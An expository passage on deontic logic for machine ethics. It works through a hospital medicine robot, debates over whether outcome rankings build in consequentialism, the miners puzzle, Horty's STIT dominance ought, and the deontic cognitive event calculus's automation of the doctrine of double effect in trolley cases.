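Most hospitals will need more than this. A pharmacist has to know that a patient missed a dose, and someone may owe the family an explanation. The system therefore has to keep the obligation to give the dose, O(d), even after it is final that the dose was not given, ¬d. The legal theorist Jaap Hage, whom Kjos-Hanssen quotes, doubts that a single logic can cover both what would ideally be the case and what one ought to do in the real world, unless it handles them in separate parts.

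Without adopting a new logic, a builder can separate what the system should do now from what it should have done. The system keeps the full ranking of the four outcomes and queries it twice. The query for the planner considers only the outcomes still available, so after a missed delivery the obligations it returns include ¬r. The query for the audit log considers all four outcomes, so O(d), the obligation to deliver, remains true and the log records a breach.

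The audit query also returns O(r), by deontic detachment. A log that compares every derived duty with the facts will therefore list two breaches, the missed delivery and the missing entry. The missing entry would be counted against the robot even though the blank is accurate. The engineer can avoid this by checking only the norms that the hospital entered. Under that check, the robot broke norm 1 and obeyed norm 3, and norm 2 never applied.

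## Ranking outcomes and whether that builds in consequentialism

In the four-outcome model of the medicine robot, an accurate blank ranks above a false entry, and the robot's duties follow from that ranking. The model contains no account of what makes one outcome better than another. An engineer could rank outcomes by the patients' health, by cost, or by how well they satisfy the hospital's norms. The definition of O(q | p) works with any of these rankings, since it only requires q to hold in the best worlds where p holds.

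Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is. Many people reject it. They think, for example, that a nurse should not lie to a patient even if the lie would do slightly more good than the truth. If O is defined to mean that we ought to do what is best, the definition seems to rule out their view before anyone adds a norm to the system.

### Van Fraassen's and Charlow's objections

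The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this objection in 1973. His target was the "axiological thesis", according to which we ought to do something just when some scale of values ranks it as better overall. Innala reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. It is a tenable ethical position that some moral conflicts have no resolution.
2. The axiological thesis rules out such conflicts.
3. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, does not rule out tenable ethical positions.
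4. The axiological thesis is therefore not part of metaethics.

Van Fraassen adds that deontic logic should rest only on metaethics, so it should not rest on the axiological thesis.

The second premise follows from the way rankings work. In an unresolvable conflict about delivery, O(d) and O(¬d) would both be true. That cannot happen as long as there is a best world, just as it cannot happen with SDL's ideal worlds. If the robot delivers in some of the best worlds and not in others, neither formula is true. A ranking therefore gives the robot a free choice where van Fraassen sees a dilemma.

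Innala replies that no deontic logic could be as neutral as van Fraassen wants. He defends a semantics by Fred Feldman that ranks worlds by their intrinsic value. For Feldman, a person ought to do p if p holds in some world she can still bring about, and every such world without p is worse than that one. Innala thinks this is what moral ought-sentences have always meant. He calls Feldman's theory "world-utilitarianism", so he openly accepts the commitment that van Fraassen complained about.

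Charlow (2018), in *Decision-theoretic relativity in deontic modality*, argues against such definitions on the ground that a theory of the meaning of "ought" "should aspire to neutrality about substantive normative questions". A question is substantive in his sense if people can fully understand the word without accepting, even tacitly, any particular answer to it. Someone can deny that we ought always to perform the act with the best outcome and still understand the word "ought", even if she is wrong about ethics.

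One might object that people can use the word "water" competently without knowing that it refers to H₂O, and that perhaps "ought" likewise refers to what is best, although many speakers don't know it. Charlow answers with a story set in 1784, when the chemistry of water was still unsettled. Two people who argued then about whether a glass of some other liquid was water would both have been irresponsible, because neither knew what the word referred to. Two people who give conflicting advice about what someone ought to do don't seem irresponsible in this way. They disagree about what to do, but both know what "ought" means.

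This argument is about an English word, and an engineer may define the symbol O however she likes. But robots usually report their conclusions to people. If O(d) means "delivery has the best results" and the screen shows "The robot ought to deliver", a nurse who rejects consequentialism will misunderstand the message. Carr (2016), in *Deontic Modals*, warns philosophers of a similar danger. Even when they define "ought" technically, their intuitions about what follows from it probably still come partly from ordinary English.

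### Ranking by compliance

A natural reply to the objection is that "best" may just mean "most compliant". The linguist Angelika Kratzer's semantics for words such as "ought" and "must" allows this reading. As Carr explains it, one starts with a list of norms, and one world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every listed norm that the other satisfies. In *A problem about preference*, Gillies spells out the method for conditional norms. A world violates a norm of the form "given p, q" if p is true and q is false there, and complies with it otherwise.

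Norms 1 to 3 give this result for the medicine robot:

| Outcome | Delivers? | Records? | Norms flouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | none |
| 2 | yes | no | norm 2 |
| 3 | no | no | norm 1 |
| 4 | no | yes | norms 1 and 3 |

Outcome 1 is better than all the others. Outcome 3 is better than outcome 4, because outcome 4 violates norm 1 as well as norm 3. These comparisons are enough to make O(d), O(r | d) and O(¬r | ¬d) true. Outcome 2 is neither better nor worse than outcome 3, because each violates a norm that the other satisfies. Ranking by compliance therefore doesn't determine what the robot should do when the record system is offline.

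Nothing in this table measures anyone's welfare, and numerical utilities don't have to either. In Shea-Blymyer's model of the rules about cottage fences, having no fence has a value of 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7. These values record the rules that fences are forbidden and that any fence must be white, without implying that fences make the world worse.

So a ranking does not have to be consequentialist. But the reply does not fully answer van Fraassen, because a ranking by compliance still excludes unresolvable conflicts whenever there is a best world. The reply also leaves open whose compliance should count, which matters when several people or robots are involved.

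### Killing one person to prevent two killings

Many opponents of consequentialism believe it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to prevent two other killings. Suppose Bob is about to kill two people, and Ann can stop him only by killing a third. Let a stand for "Ann kills one person" and b for "Bob kills two". A world where nobody kills is best on any sensible ranking, so Ann's unconditional duty not to kill is easy to represent. The difficulty arises when a ∨ b is given, because that rules out the world where nobody kills.

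| Ranking | Better outcome | Verdict given a ∨ b |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer killings are better | Ann kills one | Ann ought to kill |
| Killing is a million times worse than any other harm | Ann kills one | Ann ought to kill |
| Compliance by everyone | neither | Ann may do either |
| Compliance by Ann | Bob kills two | Ann ought not to kill |

Only a ranking by Ann's own compliance reproduces the ban on killing. Treating each killing as worse fails because two killings are still worse than one. Ranking by everyone's compliance also fails, because Ann violates the ban if she kills and Bob violates it if she doesn't, so each outcome satisfies a norm that the other violates.

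One could instead keep a single ranking for everybody and simply put Bob's two killings above Ann's one. That gives the right verdict for Ann. But suppose Bob, for his part, can stop Ann from killing her victim only by killing his two. He ought not to do it, so both of these should be true:

- O(¬a | a ∨ b): given that one of them kills, Ann ought not to.
- O(¬b | a ∨ b): given that one of them kills, Bob ought not to.

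No single ranking with a best world can reproduce both bans. Under such a ranking, neither Ann nor Bob would kill in the best worlds where a ∨ b holds, but at least one of them kills in every such world. Ann's ban requires a ranking on which her killing is worse, and Bob's requires one on which his is worse.

Defenders of the ban usually add that Ann may not kill one person today to stop herself from killing two tomorrow, so her ranking must also change with time. Feldman's semantics cannot reproduce the ban because, although his obligations belong to a particular person at a particular time, only the available worlds change with the person and time. The intrinsic value of those worlds is the same for everyone.

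A milder version of the problem arises in a hospital where several robots follow the norm "Do not make false entries". If the robots all rank outcomes by the total number of false entries on the ward, one of them will falsify a record whenever this prevents two false entries elsewhere. None of them will do this if each ranks outcomes only by the number of false entries it makes itself, even though the written norm is the same in both designs.

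### Whether every moral theory fits a ranking

If rankings can vary with the person and the time, one can represent a moral theory by putting the worlds where a person does something the theory permits in her situation at the top of her ranking. Judging her acts by the best worlds then gives the same verdicts as the theory. Philosophers call this translation consequentialising.

The recipe fails for theories that allow dilemmas. If everything Ann could do is wrong, there is nothing to put at the top. It also has trouble with rules that depend on which options are available. Suppose good manners forbid taking the largest slice of cake. A guest offered a large, a medium and a small slice may take the medium one, but not if someone else takes the large one first. No fixed ranking of slices gives both verdicts, because under a fixed ranking an option that is among the best stays among the best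 when others are removed. Charlow lists this principle among the less controversial assumptions of Kratzer's semantics, although philosophers and economists have challenged it.

One can fix the cake example by treating "taking the medium slice when it is the largest" as a separate outcome, and the same method works for almost any rule. But the more finely one describes the outcomes, the less the ranking explains, because the only way to construct it is to work out the theory's verdicts first.

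Philosophers disagree about whether representing a theory as a ranking of outcomes makes it consequentialist. Those who think it does find it hard to see how anyone could be required to do less than the best. If ordinary morality also tells each person to do what is best from her own point of view, it shares this attractive idea. Critics answer that the idea is attractive only when "best" means what is really best, which is the same for everyone. Someone may agree that one killing is better than two and still think that she must not kill.

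The critics have the better case, because consequentialism is a claim about why acts are right or wrong. A consequentialist says that an act is wrong because its outcome is bad, whereas someone who follows the recipe ranks an outcome low because the act is wrong. The two rankings may be identical, in which case a robot that uses them will behave the same way whichever explanation is correct.

### The miners

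Even when everyone agrees which outcomes are best, we may not be able to tell from a ranking what to do. The standard example comes from Donald Regan. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made it central to the study of "ought" in 2010. In the version Caso gives in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability, and water is about to flood the mine. A rescuer can block one shaft or neither. All ten miners survive if she blocks the shaft they are in, all ten die if she blocks the other, and nine survive if she blocks neither.

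| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If we rank worlds by the number of survivors, all ten miners survive in the best worlds, and the rescuer blocks a shaft in every one of them. On this ranking, she ought to block A or B, and blocking neither is forbidden. The ranking doesn't determine which shaft she ought to block, because she blocks A in some of the best worlds and B in others. Most people think she ought to block neither. Blocking a shaft has an even chance of killing all ten miners, and at best it saves one more than blocking neither.

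Definitions that look only at the best worlds therefore seem to contain a rule for choice under uncertainty. Charlow reports Carr's view that the rule in Kratzer's semantics is MaxiMax, which recommends an option that might have the best possible outcome. Charlow thinks the matter is more complicated, because worlds where the best outcome happens by luck can be ranked lower. The engineer could then rank the option of blocking neither highest.

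But Carr shows that this creates a new problem. We also want to say that if the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A. To evaluate this sentence, Kratzer's semantics discards the worlds where the miners are in B and keeps the ranking of the others. Blocking neither is still possible and ranked highest, so the sentence is false, which means a fixed ranking cannot make both verdicts true.

The example also conflicts with ordinary logic:

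1. If the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in B, she ought to block B.
3. The miners are in A or in B.
4. Therefore, she ought to block A or she ought to block B.

One response is that "ought" has an objective sense, which takes into account all the facts, known and unknown. In that sense the conclusion is true, and the rescuer ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Caso agrees that this removes the contradiction but objects that this "ought" doesn't help her decide. Kolodny and MacFarlane instead rank actions relative to a body of information. They conclude that "she ought to do q" does not always follow from "if p, then she ought to do q" and p. Even if the miners are in A, the rescuer has no duty to block it until she has that information.

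Caso adds an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are either, but who understands how water will move through the mine. If nobody blocks a shaft, A will collapse and all the water will pour into B. If the rescuer blocks A, it will hold for longer and the water will spread evenly. So the adviser tells the rescuer to block A. This information changes the ranking of the actions, although it doesn't help anyone locate the miners.

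Someone still has to specify how information changes the ranking. Comparing the average number of survivors favours blocking neither shaft, by 9 to 5. MaxiMin, which compares only the worst possible results, also favours blocking neither, by 9 to 0. If blocking neither saved only four miners, MaxiMin would still recommend it, but the average would favour blocking a shaft. Charlow notes Carr's objection that semanticists who adopted particular rules to solve the puzzle, Charlow among them, were taking sides in an ethical dispute.

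Charlow uses another puzzle, the Ellsberg problem, to show that competent speakers disagree about such rules. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", choosing the known odds both times. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle forbids this combination. A yellow ball loses both bets in the first pair and wins both in the second, so it should not affect either choice, and anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". According to Charlow, Kratzer's semantics builds in Savage's principle, although someone who rejects the principle can still understand "ought".

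Without any such assumptions, the definition is too weak to yield verdicts. Charlow therefore treats an ought-judgment as relative to a decision rule that the speaker accepts, rather than one supplied by the meaning of "ought".

Suppose a medicine robot has two unlabeled vials, one with the right drug and the other with a fatal one. It could also wait for a nurse, which would delay the patient's relief by an hour. In the best worlds the robot gives the right vial at once, so a reasoner that looks only at these worlds derives a duty to give one of the vials, even though the robot might pick the fatal one. An engineer should store the rule for handling uncertainty separately from the ranking of worlds, so that the hospital can inspect and change the rule.

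### Options that nobody can rank

Some pairs of outcomes may have no ranking. Carr gives the example of a code that tells you to call your mother every week and not to speed. If you call her but speed in one world, and don't speed but fail to call her in another, there may be no fact about which world is better. Ranking worlds by compliance with the code leaves such pairs unranked.

The result is often reasonable. In an example that Gillies takes from Kratzer, it is better to become mayor than not, and better to stay out of the pub than to go, but nobody becomes mayor without going to the pub. Neither going nor staying out is obligatory, although you ought either to become mayor or to stay out of the pub.

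Gillies objects that the method leaves too many outcomes unranked. Suppose it is better to go to the pub than not, but on Sundays it is better not to go. Today is Sunday, so you ought to stay away. But going violates the Sunday norm and staying away violates the general one, so neither outcome ranks above the other and no obligation follows. The same problem arises if the medicine robot is given the norms "Deliver the dose" and "If the doctor has cancelled the prescription, do not deliver the dose". After a cancellation, the pharmacist clearly wants the robot not to deliver, but this ranking permits the robot to do either.

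The system could ignore a general norm when a more specific one applies, but it would need facts about the world as well as the norms. Gillies shows that comparing the norms' conditions may not reveal which is more specific. Suppose it is better to go to the pub if Alex goes and better not to go if Chris goes. Neither condition is narrower than the other. But if you know that Chris goes only when Alex does, the norm about Chris becomes an exception to the norm about Alex.

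Counting satisfied norms would rank every pair of outcomes, but the ranking would depend on how the hospital divides its code into sentences. "Deliver the dose and record it" counts as one norm, but the same requirement counts as two if the code says "Deliver the dose" and "Record the dose" separately.

To find out whether a system treats two options as equally good or as unranked, an auditor can add a minor norm that only one of them satisfies. The option that satisfies it will then rank higher if the two were equally good, but they will stay unranked if compliance didn't rank them before.

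### Horty's dominance ought

John Horty's logic ranks the actions open to an agent rather than identifying the best worlds. It belongs to a family called STIT, from "sees to it that". At each moment the agent chooses an action, which leaves some possible futures open and rules out others. Every future has a utility. The agent doesn't control what others do at the same moment, so the logic compares the agent's actions under each combination of the others' choices.

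Suppose the medicine robot can take a dose to the patient's bed, leave it at the nurses' desk or return it to the pharmacy. A nurse may or may not check the desk.

| Robot's action | Nurse checks the desk | Nurse does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Take the dose to the bed | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it at the desk | 9 | 2 |
| Return it to the pharmacy | 3 | 3 |

The obligations follow in three steps:

1. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the nurse does, and better in at least one case. Going to the bed dominates returning to the pharmacy. It does not dominate leaving the dose at the desk, because 9 is more than 8, and the desk does not dominate the bed, because 2 is less than 8.
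2. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. Here the bed and the desk are both optimal.
3. The robot ought to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p.

Both optimal actions leave the dose on the ward, so the robot ought to see to it that the dose stays there. It has no duty to take the dose to the bed. If the hospital lowers the 9 to 8, taking the dose to the bed dominates the desk option and becomes obligatory.

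The method uses no probabilities, so it yields few obligations. Applied to the miners, with their location in place of the nurse's choice, it yields no duty to block a shaft and no duty to leave both open, because none of the three actions dominates another. Horty evaluates conditional obligations by comparing only the futures where the condition holds, so, as expected, the rescuer ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if they are in B.

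Dominance reasoning goes wrong when the agent's action influences the circumstances. Charlow gives the example of a smoker who reasons that smoking is more enjoyable whether or not he gets cancer, and concludes that he ought to smoke. He ignores the effect of smoking on his chance of getting cancer. STIT logics guard against this by assuming that agents who act at the same moment choose independently. The engineer has to check that assumption, which fails if the nurse can see from a light at the desk that a dose has arrived. Her choice then comes later and depends on the robot's, so the table is wrong.

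In Horty's logic, each future has one utility, shared by all agents. If Ann acts first and Bob will certainly kill two people unless she kills one, utilities that count deaths are −1 if she kills and −2 if she doesn't. Killing dominates, so Ann ought to kill. In this respect, how consequentialist the logic is depends on the utilities the engineer enters.

Giving each agent its own utilities changes the duties, but not always for the better. Shea-Blymyer describes a game in which one agent has two left shoes, the other has two right shoes, and each decides how many to give away. If both keep everything, each scores 2, and if each gives away one shoe, each scores 3. But an agent that considers only its own score does best by keeping both shoes, whatever the other does, so each ought to keep its shoes and both end up with 2. If each outcome is instead valued by the sum of the two scores, no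 action dominates another, and neither agent has a duty to keep or give away any particular number of shoes.

Shea-Blymyer explores the logic as a way to specify norms for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars and delivery drones, and cites an algorithm that checks whether a model of a system satisfies formulas of this kind. Dominance suits traffic because a car often cannot predict what other drivers will do, but it may permit too much. Suppose a car is behind a lorry before a blind bend. Waiting is worth 9 whatever happens. Overtaking is worth 10 if the road is clear and 0 if another car is coming, so waiting does not dominate overtaking, and overtaking is not forbidden. The engineer can forbid it by lowering the 10 to 8, but the number then encodes a rule against overtaking there instead of measuring how much time the passengers save.

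### The same theorems without utilities

In the case of the two intensive-care robots, Bringsjord's team used Yuko Murakami's axiomatisation of Horty's logic. Van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, build on Murakami's logic and add operators for time. Let Oᵢ(p) mean that agent i ought to see to it that p, and [i]p that agent i does see to it. □p means that p is true whatever anyone now chooses, and ◇p that p is still possible. Their axioms for obligation include:

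- Oᵢ(p → q) → (Oᵢ(p) → Oᵢ(q)), which is axiom K for each agent.
- □p → Oᵢ(p). Whatever nobody can now change is trivially obligatory.
- Oᵢ(p) → ◇[i]p. An agent with a duty has a choice that guarantees its fulfilment.
- ◇Oᵢ(p) → □Oᵢ(p). An agent's duties at a moment don't depend on what anyone chooses at that moment.
- □([i]p → [i]q) → (Oᵢ(p) → Oᵢ(q)). If every choice by which the agent ensures p also ensures q, a duty to ensure p brings a duty to ensure q.

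None of these axioms refers to utility, and Van Berkel and Lyon give them a semantics that doesn't use it either. For each agent, the modeller marks some of the currently available worlds as ideal. Each agent must have at least one choice that leads only to ideal worlds, and none of the agent's choices may lead to both ideal and non-ideal worlds. Oᵢ(p) is true if p holds in all of agent i's ideal worlds. Van Berkel and Lyon prove that this semantics validates exactly the same formulas as one with utilities and dominance.

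Part of the proof shows how to turn marks into utilities. Worlds that are ideal for every agent get higher utilities than the rest, whose utilities must fit each agent's ideal choices. The utilities are thus chosen to reproduce obligations that are already set. All the agents share these utilities, but a future's utility may differ from one moment to the next, which Horty does not allow. A modeller can therefore mark refraining as Ann's only ideal choice and find utilities to match, even if Bob will later kill two people.

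Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, describe traditional deontic STIT logic as "rooted in a utilitarian approach". They omit utilities so that they can vary the principle that ought implies can. Like that paper, *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021) marks the worlds that are optimal for each agent, whereas Murakami's semantics orders states of affairs by the agent's preferences.

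An auditor who sees only the theorems therefore can't tell whether a system is consequentialist. He has to find out where the ranking comes from. He can keep the written norms fixed and change how much good an action does, for example by making a false entry benefit ten patients instead of one. If the robot's duties change, its ranking depends on benefits as well as compliance. If they don't, he should increase the benefit further, because a consequentialist ranking may count a false entry as bad enough to outweigh the benefit to ten patients.

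## Adding time, belief and intention with a deontic event calculus

The worst outcome in the medicine robot's ranking is a false entry, where the record shows a dose the patient never had. The robot may have made the entry to hide a missed delivery, or because a faulty sensor reported that the patient had taken the cup. A ranking of outcomes treats both cases alike, so to tell them apart a builder needs formulas about what the robot believed and intended, and when.

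### Events and lasting states

The event calculus is a set of axioms for reasoning about change. Events happen at particular moments and can start or end fluents, which are states such as "the dose is in the drawer". The engineer lists which fluents each event starts and ends. A fluent holds at a given moment if an earlier event started it and no event since has ended it.

Suppose a nurse loads the drawer at 8:30 and the robot hands over the dose at 9:00. The reasoner can conclude that the dose was in the drawer at 8:45, although nobody recorded anything at that time, because it assumes that states persist until an event changes them. Without this assumption, the engineer would have to list everything that each event leaves unchanged. If the log later shows that a pharmacist removed the dose at 8:40, the reasoner withdraws its conclusion. Many builders write event calculi as logic programs,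 but Bringsjord and Govindarajulu embed theirs in a modal logic.

### Operators for belief, intention and duty

The deontic cognitive event calculus adds operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires, intends and communicates, and one for conditional obligation. Each operator takes a time and usually an agent as arguments, and users can nest the operators, as in "the nurse believes at 9:05 that the robot knew at 9:00 that the patient was asleep".

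In O(q | p), p can be any formula, but q must state that an agent performs or does not perform some action at some time. The duty also has its own time, so the robot can have a duty at eight to deliver the dose at nine. Ross's paradox cannot arise in its usual form, because "deliver the dose or throw it away" is not a single action and so cannot be q.

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that this two-place operator blocks the standard list of contradictions in SDL. They give no proof, but the claim is plausible because none of the rules they list derives one obligation from another. The rules include neither inheritance nor axiom D, so the engineer has to add a formula wherever a ban on an act should also cover more specific versions of it.

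Knowledge and belief need separate operators because one cannot freely swap terms for the same thing inside them. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, and Moe owns the knife. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, a prover could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, even if the detective doesn't know who owns the knife.

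The team's theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this mistake by replacing each modal formula with a single opaque symbol before it calls an ordinary first-order prover, so that prover can't make substitutions inside the formula. If the first-order prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the modal rules to derive new formulas and tries again. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) describe this procedure in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* but leave a proof that it is sound and complete for future work.

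### Meaning from rules instead of worlds

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds. On their account, the meaning of "intends" or "ought" consists of the inference rules that govern it. The most important rules for the medicine robot are these:

- **R1:** If an agent perceives p, it knows p.
- **R2:** If an agent knows p, it believes p.
- **R4:** If an agent knows p, p is true.
- **R13:** If an agent intends to perform an action, it perceives that the action happens.
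- **R14:** If an agent believes p, believes O(q | p), and O(q | p) is true, it knows that it intends q.

*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using the situation calculus, a related formalism for change. There, a door ought to be locked in a given situation if it is locked in every situation "deontically accessible" from that one. This is the ideal-worlds definition with situations in place of worlds, so inheritance is valid again. Obligation is also a fluent, so actions can start and end duties as they do other states. In the deontic cognitive event calculus, an obligation is instead a dated formula, and the engineer has to specify separately how long it lasts.

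Inference rules can carry semantic commitments, just as possible worlds can. R1 and R4 together imply that perception is never mistaken. If an engineer enters the faulty sensor's report as something the robot perceived, the calculus proves that the patient took the cup, so she has to enter the report as a belief instead.

The rule for belief causes a different problem, because agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never lose a belief. Suppose the robot believes at eight that the patient will be in bed at nine, but at nine it finds the bed empty. It now believes a contradiction and therefore everything, including that it has delivered the dose and that it has not.

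*Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) proposes a system that might help, built on a smaller calculus with only belief and perception. It grades beliefs from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (certain), and by default an inference can combine beliefs only if they are at most two grades apart. In the lottery paradox, someone who knows that one of a trillion tickets will win also believes of each ticket that it will lose, which implies that none will win. The first belief has grade 5 and the second has grade 2, so no inference can combine them.

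However, they prove that a belief of any grade implies the same belief at every lower grade. Anyone who is certain that some ticket will win therefore also believes it at grade 2, and can combine this with the grade 2 belief that none will, which brings back the contradiction. They describe the system as a work in progress, and this part needs repair.

### Automating the doctrine of double effect

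According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turn this doctrine into conditions on an action:

- **F1:** The action is not forbidden.
- **F2:** Its net utility, up to a chosen time horizon, exceeds a threshold.
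- **F3:** The agent provably intends at least one good effect, which must be enough to satisfy F2 by itself (F3a), and does not provably intend any bad effect (F3b).
- **F4:** No bad effect is a means to a good effect.
- **F5:** If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act.

The program omits F5 because working out what the agent would prefer if things were different takes a lot of computation, so a robot that welcomes emergencies can pass.

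The formula for F1 in the March 2017 preprint probably contains an extra negation. For an action a in a situation s, F1 holds if the premises do not prove ¬O(¬a | s). But ¬O(¬a | s) means that a is permitted, so the condition, taken literally, rejects actions that are provably permitted and accepts ones that are provably forbidden. A later passage labels formulas of this form "prohibitions", which suggests that the intended condition is that the premises do not prove O(¬a | s). That condition requires only weak permission, and a stricter builder could require a proof of ¬O(¬a | s) instead.

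### The two trolley cases

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test the conditions on two cases. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot move out of the way. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing that person in front of it, which will kill him. In their system, switching the trolley meets the conditions but pushing the person does not.

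| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the model | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result | complies | fails F4 |

Checking F1 and F3 took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together. Both the literal and the intended versions of F1 allow switching and pushing, because the premises that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe include no norm about either action. These tests therefore could not have exposed the slip.

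For F2, each death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Either action causes one death and prevents two, so each moment up to the horizon adds −1 + 2 = 1, and both actions pass. This calculation counts the prevented deaths as states that the action ends, although nobody has died yet. Otherwise, the formula would add nothing for the people saved.

The total also grows with the horizon. An action that gains only 0.01 per moment passes once the horizon is more than 50 moments away. A longer horizon can therefore make F2 easier to satisfy, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect it to make the doctrine stronger. Their expectation holds for F4, which covers more effects when the horizon is longer.

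F3a requires a proof that the agent intends to save the two people. The team manually added a formula stating that the agent ought to save both, and R14 turns this duty into an intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to derive the duty from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell human subjects to save both people. Without this formula, nothing in the model as they describe it gives the agent an intention, and neither action would comply. The formula also breaks the calculus's grammar, because it makes a state obligatory (that neither person is ever dead) instead of an action.

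F1 and F3b both depend on something being unprovable, which no program can always establish in first-order logic. In a larger model, the system might have to approve an action because a search for a bad intention ran out of time.

### Why pushing fails

To test whether one effect is a means to another, as F4 requires, the program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still occurs. (The preprint's formula subtracts the wrong set and keeps exactly those statements, but the explanation in words is clear.) Switching the trolley still saves the two if the person on the side track is removed. Without the person whom the agent would push, nothing stops the trolley and the two die, so his death counts as a means and pushing fails F4.

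This test shows only that the good result depends on the person, not that it depends on the harm to that person. Suppose the robot asks a nurse to unlock the medicine cabinet, so she misses her break. If the program removes every statement about the nurse, nobody unlocks the cabinet and the patient gets no medicine. Her missed break then counts as a means to the patient's treatment, although the robot needed only her key. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition is "far from perfect" and give the example of a bat that breaks a window, where the window is involved in both the hitting and the breaking.

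A more careful test might permit pushing. The agent arguably needs the man's body to stop the trolley but doesn't need him to die, so his death is a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the criticisms of the doctrine. The crude test gives the usual verdict because it doesn't check whether the man could have survived.

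Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is more lenient because it allows harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version covers this doctrine through the fourth condition (F4). If a builder implemented triple effect by deleting F4, the system would also approve pushing, which passes every other condition.

Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a later version that makes an exception for self-sacrifice. An agent may use a harm as a means if it knows that the harm affects only itself, so a robot could block a runaway bed with its own body. The robot needs a belief about itself *as itself*, because it might know that unit 7 will be crushed without knowing that it is unit 7. In this version the first two conditions also concern what the agent believes, so a robot that wrongly believes an action is harmless can comply. That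 is suitable for deciding whether to blame the agent, but a hospital that wants to prevent the harm needs the original version.

### Whether the doctrine is neutral

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that the doctrine "in a sense rises above" debates about which ethical theory is right, because people's judgements follow it. They cite a study by Marc Hauser and colleagues that used 19 trolley problems, and take their own two cases from it. But a consequentialist can accept that people judge this way and still think they are mistaken. The evidence is also about human agents, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged the same dilemmas differently when a robot was the agent.

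Whether an action complies with the doctrine depends partly on the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. Only the other car complies, although the two behave identically.

An auditor therefore needs access to a system's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify a black-box system this way, since asking it about its intentions relies on honest answers. A classical planner is easier to audit because its goal is explicit. However, their sketch for such planners is too strict because it counts a bad effect as a means if any step before the good effect requires it, even if that step contributes nothing to the good effect.

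### From believing in a duty to acting on it

R14 has consequences beyond the trolley cases. Let p stand for "the chart lists a dose for nine o'clock" and d for "the robot delivers the dose at nine". Suppose that O(d | p) is true, and that the robot believes both p and O(d | p). The rules in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* then give this derivation:

1. The robot knows that it intends d, by R14.
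2. It intends d, by R4.
3. It perceives d, by R13.
4. It knows d, by R1.
5. d is true, by R4.

So the robot delivers the dose. If the log shows that it did not, the premises are inconsistent and the prover can derive anything. In this calculus, a robot can fail to do its duty only if it is unaware of the duty or of the condition that triggers it. Socrates held a similar view about people, but it fits a robot poorly, because a robot may know its duty and still be unable to act, for example if the patient's door is locked. Two of the team's papers, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) and *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018), acknowledge that the rule linking intention to perception ignores agents who might not carry out their intentions.

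The derivation assumes that R13 uses the same time throughout. As printed, the rule's premise and conclusion give the action different times, so a robot that intends at eight to deliver at nine would deliver at eight.

R13 also covers only intentions to act. If the robot believes that it must not enter a room, R14 gives it the intention to stay out, but no listed rule implies that it does stay out. The robot can therefore knowingly violate norm 4 but not norm 1. This difference seems to be an accident of how the team wrote R13, and nobody is likely to defend it as a view about morality.

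The accident determines what happens when norms 1 and 4 conflict. Suppose norm 1 requires the robot to enter the room at nine and norm 4 forbids it. If the robot believes that both apply, R14 implies that it intends to enter and also intends not to enter. No listed rule makes these intentions inconsistent, and R13 then implies that the robot enters. It violates the patient's privacy because the norm that protects privacy is a prohibition. The result is worse when two duties to act conflict. If the robot ought to be at two bedsides at nine, the rules imply that it is at both. This contradicts the fact that it can only be in one place, so every statement becomes provable.

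### R14 and motivational internalism

R14 resembles motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it, at least somewhat. Externalists think motivation requires something more, such as a desire to do what is right. They point to people who seem to know what they ought to do and don't care.

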